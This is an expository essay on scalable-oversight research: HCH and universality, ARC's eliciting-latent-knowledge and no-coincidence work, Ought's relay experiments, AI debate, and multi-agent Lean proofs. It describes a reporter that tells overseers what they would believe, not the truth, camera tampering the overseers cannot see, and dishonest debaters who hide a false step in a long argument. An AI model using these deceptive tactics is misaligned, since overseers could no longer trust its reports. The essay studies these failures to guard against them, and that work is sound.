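Christiano worked through several kinds of program that HCH might have to dominate. The easiest makes short deductions from axioms. HCH can follow the deductions, see that the axioms predict the known data, conclude that they are probably true, and then derive everything else the program derives. A harder program simulates a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, one could say the program knows a lot about them, but it represents all of this as the behaviour of atoms. HCH needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, a rule that connects facts about atoms with facts about people.

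His example of "alien reasoning" is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today. It fills in a square matrix whose rows and columns correspond to yes-or-no propositions, the first of which is that the market will rise. The entry in row i and column j stands for the probability that propositions i and j are both true, so the diagonal holds the probabilities of single propositions. The entries have to satisfy certain constraints:

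- If the context implies that i is true, then "i and j" is exactly as probable as j.
- If i and j together imply k, then "i and j" is no more probable than "i and k".
- The matrix is positive semidefinite, which here means that no weighted sum of the propositions has a negative expected square.

Many matrices satisfy these constraints. The program picks the one with the largest log determinant (the logarithm of a single number calculated from all the entries) and outputs the top-left entry as its forecast.

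A small case suggests why this might work. Take one proposition that is certainly true and two others that each have probability 0.5, and let r be the probability that both of the uncertain ones are true. The determinant is

1/16 − (r − 1/4)²,

which is largest when r = 1/4. That is the right value for two independent propositions, so the program assumes no connection between them unless a constraint requires one.

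With a thousand propositions, the matrix has 500,500 different entries, and the forecasting record tests only one of them. If the program forecasts well, the other entries probably contain useful information too, and HCH has to recover it.

Christiano did not expect HCH to do this by finding an argument for why the method works. Finding the argument is a separate problem from finding the program and may be much harder. A version that people could understand might also be much longer than the program, so HCH could need a larger budget even with perfect search. He also did not expect every good strategy to have a clean argument in its favour.

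Instead, HCH would start from the program's success and search for a way to match rows to propositions so that known facts about the world explain the constraints. HCH would then compare two explanations: that this procedure just happens to produce a matrix that makes good predictions, or that the real world tends to be described by matrices with a high log determinant. The second explains both why the program respects the constraints and why its forecasts succeed, so Christiano hoped it would be simpler.

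He called the discussion "pretty speculative" and said he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that he could apply to such a case. He also hoped that finding the right matching would not be much harder than finding the program. This hope is another form of the budget claim, and Dai's objection applies directly to it.

Adam Shimi, who later wrote a longer explanation of universality with feedback from Christiano, was sympathetic to the argument but pointed out that it relies on a conjecture, which he believed, that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation. Christiano's proposal arguably needs only a weaker assumption, since HCH doesn't need to know why a heuristic works if it can find a short account of what the heuristic's internal quantities represent. But Christiano gave no proof that such an account always exists.

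### The diamond and the camera

Christiano later took up the same difficulty in another setting at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the cameras will show after a series of actions. If those actions would let a thief tamper with a camera, the model must take the tampering into account to predict the picture correctly, even though the picture looks fine. The researchers want to train a "reporter", an addition to the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

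People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. This training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the model has worked out, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would believe after seeing the video. If people label the training cases correctly, the two give the same answers on all of them. They differ when the tampering is too sophisticated for a person to notice.

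Christiano's two hypotheses about the prover, "true" and "true just in the cases I can check", have the same structure as the direct translator and the human simulator. The human simulator shows how the bad hypothesis could arise without any intent to deceive. It also casts doubt on the defence from simplicity. The human simulator must contain a person's whole model of the world, but that model has a fixed size. The direct translator must connect human concepts to the predictor's internal workings, which can become more complicated as the predictor grows, with no obvious limit. If the predictor is large enough, a preference for simple hypotheses could favour the human simulator.

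The researchers also considered using AI assistants, trained by methods such as debate and amplification, to improve human understanding until it matched the predictor's. Even assuming that the assistants were honest and did their best, the researchers found that the plan could fail, because gradient descent might produce some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than any process resembling science. For example, they suggested that a model able to explain why a particular protein folds as it does might well take much more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

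Dai had raised nearly the same worry about HCH almost three years earlier. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a strategy as soon as they could describe a plausible situation in which it failed. This means we can't infer from their counterexample how likely the failure is. They acknowledged that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but they didn't see how the argument would go.

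They did see some hope in the difference between finding and checking. If aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the code, we might need only a few years to work out which parts of the running simulation correspond to familiar things, while discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. These figures are only illustrative. The researchers could not say how people would recognize the correct correspondence for an arbitrary model, and they thought it possible that large language models do some of their thinking in alien ways that have no short explanation.

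### Coincidences in circuits

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center tried to state precisely why it expects explanations to exist. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers into a conjecture about circuits. Gowers had proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there should be an explanation that makes this unsurprising, even if it falls short of a proof.

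The circuits take 3n bits as input and produce 3n bits as output, and they are reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand to do so. The chance that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

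The conjecture is that a single efficient checking procedure exists for all such circuits. For every circuit with the property, the procedure accepts when given some advice whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept. The procedure may therefore be wrong about a few circuits, which makes the advice more like a good heuristic argument than a proof. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a much stronger claim in complexity theory.

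The Alignment Research Center wants such explanations for neural networks, whose success on their training data is also far too great to be chance. It reports that some researchers share its intuition and others don't, and that it might change direction if the conjecture were false. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the more specific aim of outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. *Returning to ARC*, by the center's returning executive director, describes the agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of network behavior and using them to detect and address misalignment.

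HCH would need more than the conjecture, which is only that short advice exists, not that anyone could find it with a budget of kN. Alignment Research Center also doesn't require its explanations to be understandable to humans, because it doesn't think it safe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will be. In HCH, however, people have to do the understanding, one small piece at a time.

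## Evidence on dividing hard problems into short pieces

In late 2018, Ought recruited programmers to test whether people can do hard thinking one small piece at a time. The programmers solved few of the problems, and people with different views of HCH later interpreted this result differently.

### Ten minutes per player

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher posting as bshlgrs (2017), had proposed the game as a relay played by email. The first player gets a problem and has ten minutes to write a message to the second, who has ten minutes to write to a third, and so on until someone solves it. The sample problem was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes, counting itself. For example, the digits of 41,063,625, which is 345³, can be rearranged to form 384³ and 405³. Shlegeris expected to make little progress in ten minutes but was 75% confident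 of solving it in five hours.

A short solution to the problem is to sort the digits of each of the first ten thousand cubes and look for five cubes that give the same string. A programmer who thinks of this could finish in one turn, but one who doesn't has little to pass on to the next programmer.

Ought gave its players a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need some mathematics and a short program. In one, players must find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers, which is one less than the number of partitions of 100. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed over to someone who had not yet seen any of the earlier work. The relay ended when a player got the right answer.

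Between September and November, 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked on them for a total of 48 hours over 288 turns, and solved four. The average problem received about seven turns, or 72 minutes of work. Ought estimated that one volunteer working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so if relays were as efficient as working alone, the players should have solved far more. But a relay that took five times as long as one person would also have failed on most of these problems, so the result doesn't show how inefficient relays are or whether longer ones would have succeeded.

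One participant later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the whole turn to read it. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. For example, one problem about primes required a fast primality test, which the participant could write without understanding the rest. The 41 players in the longest relay made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

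Ought concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient at these problems than people working alone. Players might have improved with practice, and the project's leader later said it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the poor results.

The relay also differed from HCH in that its players formed a chain rather than a tree, and each received the whole problem. The players were different people, whereas a copy of Hugh knows exactly how the next copy will read a note. Ought (2018) was developing a separate program, Mosaic, for recursive question-answering, and used the relay to see what strategies people would invent when the software did not impose recursion.

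### A failure that both sides expected

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that anyone with experience of real companies would have predicted this failure. He called his post an uncharitable rant that gave his intuitions rather than his considered view. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

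Most of Wentworth's evidence came from ordinary work. For example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth expected them to write a worse contract together than an owner who was also an expert in law. He recalled telling Christiano in the summer of 2019 that an upcoming Ought experiment would fail. The relay had ended the previous November, so he was either talking about a different experiment or predicting results that already existed.

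Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, left a clearer record of expecting the result. Before anyone played, Shah wrote that the cubes problem would take a relay more than fifty times as long as one person, or over 1,500 players. He guessed that nobody would solve it unless one player could do all of it in ten minutes. He thought that on a 45-minute problem, the fifth player might ignore the first four and work out the answer.

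Shah remained more hopeful about HCH than Wentworth. Both expected the relay to do badly, so its failure gives little reason to prefer one view over the other. A success would have been much more informative, and Shah thought Ought had chosen its experiments for what they would show if they worked.

Shah was optimistic because of differences between HCH and human organizations. Copies of a well-trained model would all be working on the task, while people in a bureaucracy often have their own aims. The same model would serve as every member of the tree, so it would have to learn an elaborate protocol only once, whereas a company must teach its procedures to every employee. A hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would also approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no human organization can. Shah said he mentioned size mostly as a reason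 not to give too much weight to intuitions like Zhu's.

Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but thought protocols should then be central to the proposals and be tested on people. He rejected the point about size because the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and because one could claim that any failing method might start to work at an enormous scale. He also expected a large tree to select for messages that people feel compelled to pass on, true or not, even if everyone in it means well. Shah agreed that size helps only if a larger tree does at least slightly better than a smaller one.

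### What 2¹⁰⁰ people could do

Size clearly helps with some tasks. If each person passes work to two copies, a tree with a hundred levels below the top has 2¹⁰⁰ people at the bottom, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. There are equally many strings of twenty symbols from an alphabet of 32, so the tree could test every formula of that length. Dividing the work takes no insight, since each person splits the list in half and gives one half to each copy, until everyone at the bottom has a single formula to test. Such a tree could find a short formula without Ramanujan's intuition if people could recognize the right one.

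But universality allows HCH only a slightly larger budget than the prover's, and Ramanujan did not test 10³⁰ candidates. Training could not reproduce the search either. After a hundred rounds, a model would have to guess which formula the search would find, and this guess is the intuition the search was supposed to replace. Shah himself expected the trained model to be a relatively bad approximation of the full tree.

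The argument from size is about a simpler question than Zhu's. Zhu asked whether a tree of people would know what the prover knows, and the tree could fail at that even if it found every formula the prover found. Shah's newsletter summarized the post soon after it appeared, as a challenge to the hope of reaching arbitrarily high capabilities by breaking reasoning down explicitly in words. The opening summary of Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* calls factored cognition controversial because many people think cognition needs "large contexts and flashes of intuition", and it treats universality as a separate topic. Both descriptions concern what the tree can do.

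### A flaw that nobody can locate

The 41 relay players knew their program gave the wrong answer but could not find the wrong line. In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a similar problem in debates between AI systems, known as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion from steps that all look plausible. The opponent may know the conclusion is false, but neither debater knows which step is wrong.

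A dishonest debater can divide a false claim into parts in a way that makes the false part too hard to find. Suppose N is a large odd number that is not prime, but the debater says it is, because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The debater then divides each half again in the same way. At least one of these claims is false, but finding it means finding a factor of N, and no published method is fast enough to do that for a suitably chosen 600-digit number. The honest debater can still show that N is not prime by dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N, since the remainder would be 1 if N were an odd prime and a computer can find that it is not. Other questions may have no such shortcut.

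The judge can't reject every long argument, because sound ones may look the same as flawed ones. HCH has this difficulty too if it checks an argument by giving each step to a different copy. Suppose there are a thousand steps and each copy is 99.9% confident in its own. If errors are independent, the probability that every step is right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, even though no copy has found anything wrong.

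In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate. A prover divides a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The estimator never has to find the flaw in the argument. If the prover doesn't know where it is either, the prover can't show that 99.9% was the wrong estimate for any particular step, and the estimator can keep doubting the conclusion.

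They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. The thousand-step argument is unstable. If each step's probability rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, the conclusion's probability rises from 37% to 90%. An average of a thousand measurements is stable, because small errors in the measurements change the average only slightly. The theorem doesn't establish that most important questions have stable arguments. It also concerns only whether the judge reaches the right answer, not whether the judge learns everything the prover knows.

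### Dozens of agents with a proof to follow

Wentworth was much more optimistic about dividing mathematical problems than about dividing problems that involve the real world. He also accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But he thought alignment would require people to divide nearly every kind of problem, and that a single subproblem they couldn't divide would ruin the result.

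In 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude divided up the work of proving Fermat's Last Theorem and wrote a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reported that this took 11 days. The first attempts had failed much as Ought's relays did, because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively.

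The agents succeeded after switching to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, describes it as a unified tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents used it to choose what to prove next and to search for results they could reuse. Once Lean accepts a theorem, other agents can rely on its statement without reading the proof. Relay players had no such assurance about the notes and code they inherited. This is good evidence that how workers pass on results can determine whether dividing the work succeeds.

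But the pieces were far larger than fifteen minutes of human work. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, the units of text that a language model produces, and proved 30,300 theorems, which averages about 200,000 tokens, or very roughly 150,000 words, per theorem. Someone who types sixty words a minute writes 900 words in fifteen minutes. The agents also had a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's published proof to follow. After a reviewer found a gap in the original, Wiles spent a year trying to fix it, first alone and then with a former student, before he realized that an approach he had discarded could work. Nobody in an HCH tree works long enough to draw on a year of failed attempts in this way.

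Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, similarly says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that the result shows what formalization can now do but reveals nothing about mathematics.

The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite groups, is an even larger case. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom, reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. About a hundred mathematicians had already divided the work of finding the original proof, which took decades and fills about 15,000 pages. The agents started from a blueprint, but Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project also found a flaw in one published argument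 and took another route, so it wasn't purely translation.

An earlier project led from Tsinghua University formalized four theorems that are steps toward the same classification. Han Yangmei (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the project's network contained 30,298 statements and 186,187 dependencies between them, and that the longest chain had 458 levels. Running independent tasks in parallel made the work only 4.2 times faster. Long chains may be part of the reason, since an agent can't finish a proof that depends on a result nobody has proved yet.

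The agents in that project also worked out shared prerequisites only once. In an HCH tree, two copies who need the same lemma must each ask for it, and the copies below them must repeat the same requests, unless the system stores answers for reuse. With an average of six dependencies per statement and chains hundreds of levels long, this repetition could make a plain tree require enormously more work than a shared network.

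### Proofs that nobody had published

Proving new theorems is a harder test because no one can give the agents a finished plan. In August 2026, OpenAI's models proved ten results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) put the cost at under $2,000 per result and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had paid to attempt without solving. Neither number would show how the models divided the work. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a new proof may be little evidence of whether the model reasoned in separate pieces.

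One set of new problems came from Ramanujan's own territory. Ramanujan Machine Group (2026), in *The Ramanujan Challenge for AI*, posed eight problems whose proofs it had not published and two that were open. The first gives the formulas

aₙ = −220n³ − 484n² − 301n − 42

bₙ = 4n²(2n + 1)²(5n − 4)(5n + 6)

and asks for a proof that the continued fraction

a₀ + b₁/(a₁ + b₂/(a₂ + b₃/(a₃ + …)))

equals 6/(3 − π). Stopping at b₃/a₃ already gives −42.37508, which is correct to five decimal places. Anyone with a calculator can therefore see that the formula is probably true, and the difficulty lies in proving it.

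The group had found most of its formulas by using a software package to explore mathematical structures called conservative matrix fields. This is some evidence against Zhu's fourth premise, because an explicit procedure produced formulas of a kind Ramanujan was famous for guessing. But mathematicians had to invent the structures first. The contestants were given the formulas, so their results are evidence about proving formulas, not discovering them.

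When the Ramanujan Challenge opened in July 2026, the leading models could not solve any of the problems from a single prompt. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) assessed 137 submissions on the eight main problems, nearly all of them probably written with AI. They judged 54 of the written proofs correct, including at least two for every problem. One contestant with no higher mathematical education found a simpler proof than the official one. Another submission gave a complete Lean proof of one of the two open conjectures, and the other remains unproved.

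The contestants reported which tools they used, but not how their models divided the problems. Some submissions included Lean code that assumed certain steps without proving them, and one such step can contain the whole difficulty of a proof. Of the written proofs that came with such code, 11% were correct, compared with 49% of those whose Lean code had no gaps.

None of these successes tests HCH directly. The models had learned far more mathematics in training than any copy of Hugh has time to learn, and Lean could catch errors that the agents missed. The projects also aimed only at correct proofs, but dominance requires more.

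The challenge's organizers ran a small test of divided checking. Three AI models graded the submissions, first directly and then with summaries. To make the summaries, separate agents read the written proof and the code, and another agent compared their accounts. The spending limits were the same for both methods. With summaries, agreement with human graders on the code rose from 54.2%, no better than calling everything "partial", to 63.3%. On written proofs it fell from 66.2% to 63.3%, a difference of about twelve verdicts out of 411. The models accepted fewer bad proofs, but the share of correct proofs they marked down rose from 28.4% to 35.8%. As Sorani and colleagues acknowledge, a single person graded each part of a submission, so some disagreements may be human mistakes.
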